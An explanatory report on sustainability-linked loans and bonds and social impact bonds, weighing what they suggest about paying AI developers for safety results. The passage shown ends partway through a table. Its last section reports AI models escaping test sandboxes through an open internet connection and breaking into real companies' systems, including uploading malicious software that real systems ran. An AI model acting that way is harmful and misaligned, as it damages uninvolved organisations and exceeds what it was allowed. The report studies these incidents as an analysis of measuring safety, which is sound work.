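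The German engineering company Dürr was unusually open in publishing the terms of a €750 million sustainability-linked loan in 2019. The interest rate falls by 2 basis points if Dürr's score from the rating firm EcoVadis rises from 55 to at least 62, and rises by 2 basis points if the score drops to 40 or less. Either change is worth €150,000 a year if Dürr borrows the full amount. When the investment company 3i Infrastructure announced a £900 million sustainability-linked loan in 2021, it did not disclose which measure the rate depended on or how much the rate could change.

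Kim and colleagues considered three reasons why a company might want such a loan. If the loan is a real incentive, the company's record should improve afterwards. If it mainly certifies a good record, the record should stay good. If the company is greenwashing, using the label in place of real effort, the record should get worse.

To find out, the researchers matched each borrower with a company in the same country and industry that had similar finances and environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings but never took out a linked loan. They then compared the three years before the loan with the three years after it, for 305 transparent borrowers and 130 with secret terms.

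| Change relative to matched companies | Transparent terms | Secret terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall ESG rating (out of 100) | +1.6 points | −1.8 points |
| Emissions rating (out of 100) | No significant change | −3.4 points |
| Direct emissions per dollar of revenue | No significant change | About 29% higher |

The 1.6-point improvement disappears when Kim and colleagues use other statistical methods, and it didn't come with lower emissions. The transparent borrowers' emissions per dollar of revenue rose by an estimated 13%, though this could easily be chance. The decline among borrowers with secret terms appears with every method. Before the loan, both groups had ratings about 9 points above those of other companies with similar finances, so borrowers with secret terms lost up to a third of their lead when their ratings fell by 2 or 3 points.

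The results are consistent with transparent borrowers using the loans to certify their sustainability and the others using them to greenwash. But they don't show that signing a secret contract makes a company pollute more. A company that already plans to expand a polluting business has a good reason not to disclose its targets, and matching companies on past performance can't account for their plans.

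Two other studies used different ratings and also found no improvement. Auzepy and colleagues at the University of Giessen studied 595 linked loans made to listed companies in the European Union and the United States between 2017 and 2022. They compared borrowers with similar companies that had ordinary loans, before and after each borrower's first linked loan. Neither the borrowers' overall ratings from the firm MSCI nor their environmental, social and climate scores changed significantly.

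In 2023, Du and colleagues published a study of 1,606 sustainability-linked loans from 2017 to 2021. Where they could find out what a contract measured, they looked up the matching category in RepRisk, a database of companies' ESG problems. After signing, borrowers were more likely than their peers to have a negative event in that category. Their overall ratings didn't improve either, compared with those of companies in the same country and industry that took out ordinary loans in the same year.

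Kim and colleagues cite a conflicting 2023 study by Dursun-de Neef, Ongena and Tsonkova, which found that European companies' ratings improved after they took out sustainability-linked loans. Kim and colleagues think such conflicts may arise because other researchers combine transparent and secret loans. A sample with more transparent borrowers would show better results, but that alone wouldn't turn no change into a clear improvement.

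### Better ratings without lower emissions

Rating firms often disagree about the same company. The main rating that Kim and colleagues used also ranks companies against one another, so a borrower's score can fall simply because other companies improved. Emissions are better evidence, at least for the environmental targets that most of these loans use.

de Novellis, Perdichizzi and Stella (2026), in *Do sustainable loans deliver?*, compared linked loans with green loans, which a company must spend on environmental projects such as wind farms. Their 3,859 loans from 2018 to 2022 included 196 linked loans and only 30 green ones. The rest were ordinary loans, which served as the comparison group. They looked at each borrower's total carbon emissions one, two and three years later, adjusting for its size, industry, finances and main bank.

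| Three years after the loan, compared with ordinary borrowers | Green loans | Linked loans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emissions, all loans | 12.1 lower | 1.7 lower (not significant) |
| Emissions, closely matched companies | 14.9 lower | 0.2 higher (not significant) |

The units are missing from the paper, so the table is useful only for comparing the two kinds of loan. Green-loan borrowers had much lower emissions than ordinary borrowers from the second year on, while the emissions of sustainability-linked borrowers were never clearly different from those of ordinary borrowers.

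The result for green loans is less convincing than it looks. There were only 30 loans, so a few unusual companies could account for most of the difference. The analysis also doesn't adjust for emissions before the loan, so the green borrowers may already have been cleaner. De Novellis and colleagues warn against treating their results as strictly causal.

They also looked separately at 44 linked loans with explicit, measurable environmental goals. After three years, these borrowers' environmental ratings were about 8 points higher than those of other linked borrowers, or 12 points higher among closely matched companies. But their emissions were no lower. Rating firms may reward companies for publishing clear goals, or 44 loans may be too few to reveal a modest fall in emissions.

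de Novellis and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues as having shown that clearer, more verifiable targets go with better results, including on emissions. This is too generous. The transparent borrowers in that study did better than the secretive ones mainly because the secretive ones got worse, and their own emissions didn't fall. Kim and colleagues also classed a loan as transparent if its measure was public, even if its target wasn't, so a transparent loan could still have a vague target or an easy one.

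The same could happen with a rating of AI developers' safety. If the rating gave credit for published policies and detailed reports, a developer could raise its score while its models caused just as much harm.

### What borrowers and banks get out of it

Companies don't seem to take out linked loans to save money. Du and colleagues compared linked and ordinary loans that the same bank made to the same borrower in the same year, and found no significant difference in the initial interest rate. Kim and colleagues also found no difference in interest, but linked loans had higher fees. Including fees, linked loans cost 8 to 13 basis points more than ordinary loans if their terms were transparent, and 16 to 18 more if the terms were secret.

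The discounts are too small to offset the extra costs that Kim and colleagues found. The packaging company Crown can earn a discount of at most 5 basis points, so a borrower on its terms would pay 3 to 13 basis points more than on an ordinary loan even if it met every target. Some borrowers give their discount to charity, according to an earlier version of Auzepy and colleagues' paper.

Companies probably take out sustainability-linked loans for the label, which may impress investors. Kim and colleagues studied share prices from the day before to five days after 814 announcements of linked loans. Compared with what movements in world markets would predict, the shares of transparent borrowers rose by 0.45% on average, and those of secretive borrowers fell by 0.92%. A 0.45% rise adds $45 million to the value of a $10 billion company. A 5-basis-point discount on the average linked loan, which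 is about $495 million, saves at most $250,000 a year.

But a company can't count on such a rise. Auzepy and colleagues found that American borrowers' shares fell by 0.49% on average around the loan announcement, especially when the loan had environmental targets, while European borrowers' shares hardly moved. They suggest that American investors may have become sceptical of ESG goals in general or may suspect greenwashing. Transparent borrowers might also be better-run companies that had other good news to announce.

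Banks may have benefited too, at least at first. Du and colleagues (2023) found that banks making sustainability-linked loans attracted more deposits than similar banks, perhaps from customers who cared about the environment. The researchers found no evidence that the banks were picking safer borrowers.

In March 2026, Du and colleagues released a revised version that reverses both findings. They had extended their data to 2024, bringing the total to 5,600 loans, and now find that banks do pick safer borrowers for linked loans. If a company's estimated chance of defaulting within three months was one percentage point higher, its loan was 3.9 percentage points less likely to be linked. Linked borrowers later defaulted less often, by about 3 percentage points, but this difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the companies' earlier credit ratings.

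Du and colleagues take this as a sign that the loans do little to change behaviour. The loans didn't make companies much less likely to default, but they were never meant to. A company can cut its emissions without becoming a safer borrower, so this finding is weak evidence about whether the environmental targets worked.

The deposit results changed as the researchers added later loans.

| Linked loans included | Banks' yearly deposit growth after the loans, relative to similar banks |
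| --- | --- |
| 2016–2017 | 5.9 percentage points faster |
| 2016–2019 | 4.3 points faster |
| 2016–2020 | 2.6 points faster |
| 2016–2021 | No significant difference |
| 2016–2024 | 2.0 points slower |

Du and colleagues call the later pattern an outflow, but the figures compare growth rates, so these banks' deposits may still have been growing. They think depositors had begun to suspect greenwashing, which is possible, but few people know what kinds of corporate loans their bank makes. The banks that made linked loans also had about three times the market value of the others. Large and small banks may have lost deposits at different rates when interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, for reasons unrelated to these loans.

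Bankers may also have had personal reasons to make the loans. In the main comparison, a bank's loans were 35 percentage points more likely to be linked after it first tied executives' pay to ESG goals. However, both practices were spreading over the same years, and this comparison doesn't adjust for the general trend. If the effect is real, it is another case of paying for outputs, because staff can collect a reward for making linked loans whether or not any borrower pollutes less.

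### The market's rise and fall

The market grew more than a hundredfold in five years and then shrank abruptly, according to the figures in Du and colleagues' 2026 version.

| Year | New linked loans | Share of all corporate lending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | $6 billion | 0.1% |
| 2018 | $72 billion | 1.0% |
| 2020 | $261 billion | 4.4% |
| 2021 | $777 billion | 9.8% |
| 2022 | $292 billion | 4.2% |
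| 2023 | $277 billion | 4.2% |
| 2024 | $337 billion | 3.8% |

Du and colleagues describe a steady decline after 2021, but the amount lent rose again in 2024. Its share of all lending still fell, because other lending grew faster. These figures show a 57% drop between 2021 and 2024, while the Loan Market Association's show a drop of only 24%.

The trade publication GlobalCapital blamed the banks and borrowers. According to its *How sustainability-linked loans went wrong* (2024), companies had rushed to get linked loans, often by adding targets to credit lines they weren't using. Critics complained that the targets were easy and the interest adjustments tiny, and banks began to worry about being accused of greenwashing. Some bankers also wondered why they needed a special product if they should be considering every borrower's environmental record anyway. By early 2024, GlobalCapital could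 hardly find a loans banker willing to defend the product.

In June 2023 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority also warned banks about weak incentives, conflicts of interest and unambitious targets in sustainability-linked loans. GlobalCapital describes one such conflict, in which banks used the loans as an easy way to win recognition from regulators for sustainable finance. A bank that uses the loans this way has little reason to insist on a hard target, because the borrower could go to a less demanding bank.

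The industry has responded by tightening its own rules. The Loan Market Association and two sister organisations first published their principles for linked loans in 2019 and last revised them in March 2025. Du and colleagues say the latest version puts more emphasis on ambitious targets and on measures that matter to the borrower's business, and gives stronger guidance on outside reviews. The association's earlier guidance recommended that borrowers using an ESG rating as their measure explain why it suits their business. Auzepy and colleagues found that borrowers were already using ratings less often by 2022.

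The principles are still voluntary, and lenders often ignored the earlier versions. These studies cover only loans made before the 2025 revision, so they can't show whether it has helped. The smaller market might also be better if the borrowers who left mostly wanted an easy label.

### Small rewards, weak targets or secrecy?

The interest adjustments are probably too small to cover much of the cost of meeting a target. Suppose the cement maker with the $1 billion loan produces 10 million tonnes of cement a year. Cutting its emissions from 600 to 585 kilograms per tonne would avoid 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Meeting its target, rather than missing it by a wide margin, would save the company $1 million in interest, or about $6.70 for each tonne avoided. If the cuts cost $50 a tonne, the saving would cover about 13% of the bill. That might be enough if the company was already close to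 making the cuts, but not otherwise.

The reward can be even smaller for credit lines. Kim and colleagues found that companies with secret terms used only 9% of their available credit before the loan, compared with 23% for matched companies, and this didn't change significantly afterwards. If a company borrows 9% of an average-sized linked credit line, a 5-basis-point discount is worth about $22,000 a year.

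There is one sign that the discounts matter to some borrowers. Companies renegotiate about a quarter of these credit lines before they end. Transparent borrowers were less likely to do so after their ESG ratings improved, perhaps because they were earning a discount and wanted to keep it. But companies with improving ratings may also be doing well in other ways, and so have less need to renegotiate.

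Weak targets are another likely cause. Auzepy and colleagues found public information on the measures in 364 of their loans and scored each loan from 0 to 6, with one point for each of these qualities:

1. The measure fits the company's existing sustainability goals.
2. It covers something likely to affect the company's finances.
3. It is possible to measure objectively.
4. The target has a clear benchmark, such as an industry standard.
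5. The interest rate can rise as well as fall.
6. An outside reviewer checks the result at least once a year.

The average score was 3.5. Most loans did well on the first and third points, but only 15% had a clear benchmark, 40% explicitly included a penalty, and half had a yearly outside check. The oilfield services company Schlumberger signed a sustainability-linked loan before it had set official sustainability targets.

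Without a benchmark, nobody outside the deal can tell whether the company would have met the target anyway. The same problem made Utah's preschool contract so expensive, though here it costs the lender much less. A company that wanted an easy target would have good reason to leave out the benchmark, but a missing benchmark doesn't prove that the target is easy.

The second quality on the list is a questionable test of public benefit. Auzepy and colleagues found that 42% of the loans used measures unlikely to affect the borrower's finances. This is a flaw for an investor, but a company's pollution can do great harm to other people without costing the company anything, and an outside payment would be most useful in those cases. Much of the harm from AI could likewise fall on other people without costing the developer anything.

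Some measures would also be poor guides to serious danger even if their targets were demanding. The cost of a 2019 loan to the industrial company Johnson Controls depended partly on the company's rate of recordable injuries. This kind of figure misled BP's managers before the Texas City explosion. About 6% of the measures that Auzepy and colleagues collected concerned employees' health and safety.

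Adding more measures doesn't seem to help. Loans with more measures tended to have lower scores, and dividing a 5-basis-point adjustment among several goals leaves very little money for each. More than a third of the 364 loans had just one measure and only two had five, although GlobalCapital complains that borrowers use far too many and describes five as common.

It isn't clear how much difference better-designed targets would make on their own. In the earlier version of their paper, Auzepy and colleagues found that companies with better ESG ratings also set better-designed targets. If these companies later did well, it would be hard to tell whether the targets had helped or the companies would have done well anyway.

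Secrecy might also weaken the loans, because almost nobody will notice if a company misses a secret target. Missing a public one may prompt awkward questions from customers and shareholders, which could hurt the company more than paying a few extra basis points of interest. GlobalCapital reports that companies often keep the yearly targets in their loans private because their official public targets are for 2025 or 2030. But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because the transparent borrowers didn't cut their emissions either.

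For an AI developer, these adjustments would be trivial. If it borrowed $10 billion, a 5-basis-point discount would save it $5 million a year. If it had $20 billion in yearly revenue, delaying a model by one week to fix a safety problem and losing only 5% of that week's revenue would cost it about $19 million, nearly four times that saving. A bank is unlikely to offer a much larger discount, because it would be giving up its own income to pay for safety that mostly benefits other people.

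## How do investors behave when returns depend on results?

Investors in social impact bonds watch results closely, but when results are bad they often ask the outcome payer for better terms. Holders of sustainability-linked bonds have even less reason to be strict, because they earn more when the company misses its target. In theory, both instruments work because investors with money at risk will choose good projects, press for improvement and bear the loss if a project fails. In Commissioning Better Outcomes, the English lottery programme that provides the fullest evidence, investors did press for improvement but often tried to avoid the losses.

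### Small returns and willing investors

According to Ronicle and colleagues, investors put £11.3 million into 24 of the programme's projects and got back £11.6 million, a gain of about 3% over several years. They made an average profit of £96,000 on fifteen projects and lost a total of £1.1 million on the other nine, or about £120,000 each. The evaluation also gives an average loss of £226,000, but that doesn't fit the total. Contracts often capped what investors could earn, but investors could lose their whole investment if a project failed, so one bad project could cancel out the gains from several good ones.

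Few people who mainly wanted money would invest for returns like these. Besides the charities and corporate social responsibility arms, a few pension funds took part, partly to diversify. One fund promised its investors only that their money would keep up with inflation.

Most of the money came through specialist funds run by three managers: Bridges Fund Management, Social Finance and Big Issue Invest. They backed all but one of the projects that Ronicle and colleagues studied in depth. Their funds made small projects possible, because a manager with a standing pool of money doesn't have to find new investors for each project. In 2013, investors thought deals under £1 million weren't worth the cost of arranging, but the typical deal in this programme was about half that size.

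These investors do not seem to have been very selective. None of the projects studied in depth struggled to find money. The evaluators also looked at 20 projects that never started, and these had failed for reasons other than a lack of investors, such as weak support from local partners or trouble agreeing on a measure. Some bad projects may have failed before an investor had to reject them. But investors also backed several projects whose forecasts relied on very little data and turned out to be much too optimistic, which a careful investor should have noticed.

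### Pressure on the charities

Once a project was running, the fund managers became much more active. They paid for extra staff, sometimes more than a programme's own guidelines recommended, so that the service could always take new clients. They also let charities change services that weren't working, as happened at Reconnections, a loneliness project, and at a telemedicine project in north-west London for people near the end of life. A cautious investor might have paid only for proven methods.

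Investors could also be strict. One charity told the evaluators in 2020 that its investor had put it on a performance improvement plan during the Covid pandemic and withheld money for its overheads, which put its finances at risk. Other charities felt stuck between a demanding investor and an unenthusiastic council. The investors were monitoring performance, but withholding money from a struggling charity could easily make its work worse.

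Councils had little say over who did the monitoring. The performance manager usually came with the investment, and even when somebody chose one separately, there was rarely any competition. A council that thought a manager was too harsh or too expensive couldn't easily find another.

### Changing the terms

An investor can protect its money by improving a project's results or by getting a higher price for them. In every closely studied project that was at risk of missing its central forecast, somebody renegotiated the terms or tried to. Very often the fund manager led the negotiations or pressed the charity to ask for new terms. Payers then paid more for fewer outcomes, or paid for initial assessments when they had agreed to pay only for outcomes.

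In a hypothetical example, investors put £900,000 into a job programme, and a council agrees to pay £2,000 for each person who finds work. Partway through, it becomes clear that only 300 people will find work instead of the expected 500. The investors then ask the council to pay more per person.

| | Original plan | Poor results, old price | Poor results, new price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People in work | 500 | 300 | 300 |
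| Price for each | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,800 |
| Council pays | £1,000,000 | £600,000 | £840,000 |
| Investors' gain or loss | +£100,000 | −£300,000 | −£60,000 |

The new price moves £240,000 of the loss from the investors to the council. The council had wanted to avoid this risk, but it has strong reasons to agree. If it refuses, the investors may stop funding the service, and the council would still be responsible for the people who depend on it. Its officials would also have to explain why they had approved a project that collapsed. And £840,000 is less than the £1 million they had budgeted.

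Ronicle and colleagues found that councils reasoned roughly this way. In the Mental Health and Employment Partnership, for example, councils accepted new terms to keep the service running. The National Lottery Community Fund was in an even more awkward position, because its purpose is to support charities. Where charities shared the financial risk, the Fund sometimes raised the price of outcomes to keep them solvent.

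In some projects, the investors reasonably argued that they couldn't control how many people a council referred or how complicated those people's problems were. If a council refers half as many clients as it promised, the investors shouldn't be blamed for the shortfall. However, in all but one of the closely studied projects, the contract had never clearly specified which risks the investors were taking, and they had appeared to be taking all of them.

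Without the renegotiations, the investors might have lost money overall. Their total gain was about £317,000, less than 1% of the £43.3 million that payers spent on outcomes. If the new terms raised those payments by at least 1%, and the extra money reached the investors, they would have lost money without it.

A government could face the same problem with a contractor that protects hospitals against AI-assisted break-ins. If the contractor fell behind and its investors threatened to leave, the government couldn't let the protection lapse while it looked for a replacement. The government's threat to withhold payment would be more believable if it had a second contractor ready, or money set aside to run the service itself.

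### Guarantees and first-loss capital

Investors can also reduce their risk before a project starts. They can get a guarantee, in which someone else promises to cover part of their loss, or bring in first-loss capital from an investor who agrees to lose its money before the others lose any. Both make it easier to raise money, but they make an investor's decision to take part much weaker evidence that a project is good.

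Suppose a bank lends $1 million to a project and receives $1.1 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The bank breaks even on average if the chance of success is about 91%. If a foundation guarantees 83% of the loan, as on Rikers Island, the bank breaks even at about 63%, so it can lend to a project that is much less likely to succeed. It also has less reason to pay for close monitoring, because failure would cost it $170,000 instead of $1 million.

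When a project partly succeeds, first-loss capital absorbs losses before other investors lose anything. In a £1 million project, a foundation might put in £300,000 as first-loss capital and other investors the remaining £700,000. If the project repays £800,000, the foundation loses £200,000 and the others lose nothing. The others lose money only if repayments fall below £700,000, so they have little reason to worry about ordinary underperformance.

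Two of the English projects used this arrangement: West London Zone, which supports schoolchildren, and Zero HIV, which paid for HIV testing. Ronicle and colleagues count it as one of the programme's successful innovations, because it attracted organisations that would otherwise have found the projects too risky.

The guarantor still bears risk, and a foundation with $6 million at stake might judge a project more carefully than a bank would. But foundations normally give money away. If the foundation would have supported the same project with a grant, its guarantee shows only that it likes the project. A government that relies on investors knowing more than it does, as in Tortorice and colleagues' theory, should check how much the investors could lose after any guarantees and who covers the rest.

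### Bondholders who gain from failure

When a company misses the target on a sustainability-linked bond, its bondholders usually receive extra interest, called a step-up. Someone who holds $1 million of a bond with a 25-basis-point step-up earns an extra $2,500 a year if the company misses the target. The bondholder is better off unless the miss makes the company more likely to default.

Bondholders might accept a lower yield, the annual return on the price they pay, in return for this possible extra income. If the yield is low enough, the company can save more than it would ever pay in penalties. *Who pays for sustainability?* (Kölbel and Lambillon, 2022) tested this by matching 145 linked bonds with ordinary bonds from the same companies. *Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds* (Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers, 2024) used a closer comparison, and the two papers reached opposite conclusions.

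| | Kölbel and Lambillon | Feldhütter and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linked bonds studied | 145 | 75 |
| Compared with | An ordinary bond issued about 17 months earlier on average | Two ordinary bonds on the same day |
| Main price difference | Yield 9 basis points lower at issue (not significant) | Label alone lowers the yield by 1 to 2 basis points |
| Do larger penalties raise the price? | No clear relationship | Yes |
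| Average saving exceeds the largest possible penalty? | Yes | No |

Kölbel and Lambillon estimate that the average company saves $7.1 million over the life of the bond and faces a maximum penalty of $4.1 million. They call the difference a free lunch, since the company comes out ahead even if it misses every target. But the saving exceeded the maximum penalty for only 64 of the 145 bonds. With a bond of average size, length and yield gap, a company would save about $2.6 million and face a maximum penalty of about $3.1 million, so the $7.1 million average must depend on some large bonds with unusually low yields.

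The comparison is also noisy, because interest rates can change a lot in 17 months. When Kölbel and Lambillon adjusted for this, the yield gap grew to about 22 basis points and became statistically significant. It came almost entirely from bonds issued in 2021, and those issued in the first half of 2022 had no clear advantage.

Feldhütter and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using same-day prices. To isolate the value of the label, they used 24 bonds whose penalties go to charity or carbon offsets, so bondholders gain nothing from a missed target. For the other bonds, investors paid 58 cents more per $100 than for an equivalent ordinary bond, while the penalties could be worth at most about $1.04. This premium disappeared after they adjusted for how easily investors could trade each bond. With or without the adjustment, the premium companies received was no more than the penalties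 could cost them.

Feldhütter and colleagues' method is better for deciding whether investors generally misprice these bonds. But they mostly used prices from after the bonds were issued, while a company's saving depends on the price at issue. In 2021, eager buyers may well have given some companies a saving for nothing in return.

The targets were fairly easy to meet. Feldhütter and colleagues used companies' past results to estimate the chance that they would miss, and got 14% to 39%, depending on how much effort they assumed the companies would make in future. The 39% estimate assumes that each company continues its past trend, in which case most would meet their targets without trying harder, although a 39% chance of missing isn't negligible.

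### Late target dates and early repayment

A step-up costs the company less than it appears if the target date comes late in the bond's life. The bonds in Kölbel and Lambillon's sample last 7.1 years on average, but a missed target raises the interest rate for only 3.0 years. A 25-basis-point step-up therefore averages about 11 basis points a year over the bond's life.

The interest rate on cement company Holcim's €850 million bond rises by 75 basis points, an unusually large step-up, if the company misses its 2030 emissions target. But the bond matures in 2031. If Holcim pays the higher rate for one year, the penalty is about €6.4 million, or roughly 7 basis points a year over the bond's life. A late target date can be reasonable, since a cement company needs years to change its plants, and a larger step-up could make up for the delay.

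Some contracts also let the company avoid the penalty altogether by repaying the bond before the target date (De Witte 2026, *Is it time to regulate sustainability-linked bonds?*). By value, about two-thirds of the bonds in Kölbel and Lambillon's wider sample of 441 allow early repayment. More than 60% of all corporate bonds in rich countries do too, so the clause alone doesn't show that a company plans to escape a penalty.

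Early repayment is also expensive if interest rates have risen. A company paying 2%, or 2.25% after a missed target, wouldn't replace that debt with a new bond at 4%. If new bonds cost 1.5%, it would probably repay early anyway and escape the penalty as a side effect. Some contracts also require a company that repays early to pay bondholders more than the market price.

Lefournier (2023) calls the basic design of these bonds a no-win situation for companies and investors. According to de Witte, their sales in the European Union have fallen by more than two-thirds since 2021, and in 2025 they made up about 0.8% of all bonds sold there, compared with 15.8% for green bonds.

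### Enel's missed target

The largest known test came in 2024. The Italian power company Enel had promised to cut its direct emissions to 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour in 2023, but emitted 160, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *Small miss for Enel, big step for the sector*. As a result, the interest rate rose by 25 basis points on ten bonds, together worth €5.75 billion plus $4.75 billion.

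Enel missed its target by 12 grams and paid the same penalty as it would have for making no cuts at all. It had cut its emissions rate by 30% in one year, from 229 grams, and by 56% since 2017.

The step-up costs Enel about €25 million a year. The bond investor TwentyFour Asset Management estimated the total at €83 million over the bonds' remaining life, while GlobalCapital's *After its step-up, Enel should issue an SLB* put it at up to €96 million. Feldhütter and colleagues calculate that the yearly cost is 0.44% of Enel's interest bill. Missing the target also raised the rate on a €13.5 billion credit line, but by only 5 basis points, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024).

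Enel's bondholders gained when the company missed its target and had to raise coupons. On the day Enel announced the increase, a linked bond due in 2027 outperformed a similar Enel bond without the target, according to Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds*. Another linked bond had beaten its ordinary equivalent in October 2023, after a research institute said that Enel was on course to miss, according to The Star's *More ESG bond-risk trigger events likely* (2023). Investors had no financial reason to be angry, and TwentyFour Asset Management describes the overall reaction as muted to slightly positive. The Greek utility PPC had missed a target earlier, and S&P Global (2023) quotes a banker who saw no notable market reaction.

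Enel's reputation doesn't seem to have suffered much. GlobalCapital blames the Italian and Spanish governments, which made power companies burn more coal after Russia invaded Ukraine, and says the company didn't lose face. It also praises Enel for not trying to avoid the payment. But repaying the bonds early to avoid it would have made little sense, because the euro bonds paid at most 0.5% before the step-up and new borrowing would have cost far more.

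Supporters of the bonds saw the miss as good news because it showed that companies don't always set targets they are sure to meet. One investor worried that such misses could weaken companies' motivation, according to the pensions magazine IPE. That seems plausible if a company learns that missing a target leads to only a small financial penalty and no embarrassment.

Other companies have avoided the penalty. In July 2026 the supermarket chain Tesco announced in *Satisfaction of 2029 ESG Note GHG KPI Condition* that it had scored 68% on its emissions measure, against a required 60%, so the rate on a €750 million bond would stay at 0.375%. The wide margin could reflect hard work or an easy target. Ritchie (2026) reports in *Los bonos sostenibles premian ahora a quien anticipa incumplimientos* that in the same month the bank Barclays saw opportunities to profit from linked debt when companies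 miss their targets.

### Repayment, reputation or results

Bond buyers seem to look mainly at what they will be paid. Feldhütter and colleagues found that prices rise with the size of the penalty, while the label itself is worth almost nothing. Kölbel and Lambillon's results suggest that reputation matters more to investors. They found that a company's first linked bond yielded about 30 basis points less than its later ones, perhaps because investors took it as a sign that the company was serious. That estimate deserves less weight because it comes from the same noisy comparison as their other results.

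Even investors who care about the environment would struggle to pick the companies that are really improving. As de Witte points out, a company with a demanding target has no accepted way to prove that its target is more demanding than anyone else's. Investors can check whether Enel reached its target of 148 grams, but they can't easily tell what it would have done without the bond.

The English investors cared more about results, and most of those who lost money were still satisfied. But they backed projects that didn't measure how many outcomes would have happened anyway. An investor who earns money for every outcome has no financial reason to measure this, and a strict test would add to their risk. Someone involved in Zero HIV told the evaluators that, without a baseline or comparison group, they couldn't tell their finance director with certainty that the bond had made the difference.

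An AI developer's bondholders would probably focus mostly on the payment measure as well. On $10 billion of bonds, a 25-basis-point step-up would cost the developer $25 million a year, slightly more than the one-week delay in the earlier example. That might influence a close decision about when to release a model. But the bondholders would earn the $25 million if the developer missed the target, and they would have no financial reason to push for a harder target or a stricter verifier.

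Investors' trading could still provide a warning. If a developer sold a linked bond and an otherwise identical ordinary bond, a rise in the linked bond's relative price would suggest that investors expected the developer to miss its target. If the penalty for a miss were worth $1 per $100 of debt, a price gap of 60 cents would imply very roughly a 60% chance of a miss. Enel's bond gave a signal like this six months early, but outsiders could follow Enel's emissions, whereas they would know much less about an AI developer's internal safety tests. Price gaps this small can also disappear after adjusting for how easily the bonds trade.

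## Which AI safety results can be measured?

A payer can measure AI safety well when the harm is fairly common, people outside the company notice it, and humans doing the same job without AI provide a comparison. Driverless cars are the best example. Frontier models mostly lack these advantages, and counting incidents can't measure the risk of the disasters that worry people most.

A payer could look at harm that has occurred, a model's behaviour in real use, its behaviour in tests, or the procedures its developer followed. The table uses examples from 2026.

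| Evidence about frontier models | Example | How often it happens | Compared with | Who holds the records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm that occurred | A model breaks into a real company's systems | A handful of known cases | No good benchmark | The developer, and the victim if it notices |
| Behaviour in real use | A model works around a restriction | Under 0.01% of one model's responses | Earlier models | The developer |
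| Behaviour in tests | A model uses a password from outside its test environment | 3% to 39% of scenarios | Earlier models on the same test | The developer or an outside tester |
| Procedures followed | The developer finishes its tests before a release | Every release | A list of requirements | The developer |

The evidence gets easier to collect further down the table, but it also gets further from actual harm.

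### Driverless cars

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, analysed more than 270 million miles that its cars had driven without a human at the wheel, up to June 2026. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) reports that Waymo also expressed the result, for the first time, as a number of crashes avoided. That number and the percentage are enough to calculate how many crashes Waymo's cars had and how many human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance.

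| Over 271 million miles | Injury crashes | Per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected from human drivers | About 1,026 | 3.8 |
| Waymo's cars | About 185 | 0.7 |
| Crashes avoided | 841 | 3.1 |

With this many crashes, chance adds little uncertainty. If the figure for human drivers is right, the 95% range for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. But that figure is an estimate of crashes that never happened. If human drivers would have had 25% fewer crashes than estimated, Waymo avoided about 585 crashes instead of 841, and a payer offering $10,000 per avoided crash would owe $5.9 million instead of $8.4 million. The Utah preschool contract had the same weakness, but the estimate for human drivers has a much better basis because millions of people drive on the same roads.

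Waymo produced this analysis itself, but it would struggle to hide an injury crash from the other driver, the police and the insurers, so outsiders can make their own estimates. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026) objects in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. That is a good reason to doubt the exact size of the gap, but messy records alone probably don't explain one this large.

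The institute's results also varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. If a company drove half its miles in Phoenix and half in San Francisco, and human drivers crashed equally often in both, its average reduction would be about 56%. Driving 80% of its miles in Phoenix instead would raise the average to 68% without making any car safer. A payer could prevent this by setting a separate target for each city.

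Crash counts also miss dangerous driving that hurts no one. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Fortune reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Waymo says the episode caused no collisions or injuries, so it would not add to the count of injury crashes. By the end of the month the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

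None of this contradicts the 82% figure. But an average over past miles is weak evidence about conditions the cars have rarely driven in, and California's regulators acted without waiting for a crash. A payer could reasonably reward Waymo for fewer injuries, as long as a regulator could still take the cars off the road.

### Break-ins that the victims hadn't noticed

In July 2026 the AI developer OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

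In each test, Claude had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then identified the company as real and stopped.

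Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. Staff had found the records while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

A payer might offer a developer a $10 million yearly bonus and deduct $1 million for each serious incident the developer reports. The table applies that hypothetical contract to Anthropic's searches.

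| Extent of the search | Serious incidents reported | Bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search, only complaints from victims | 0 | $10 million |
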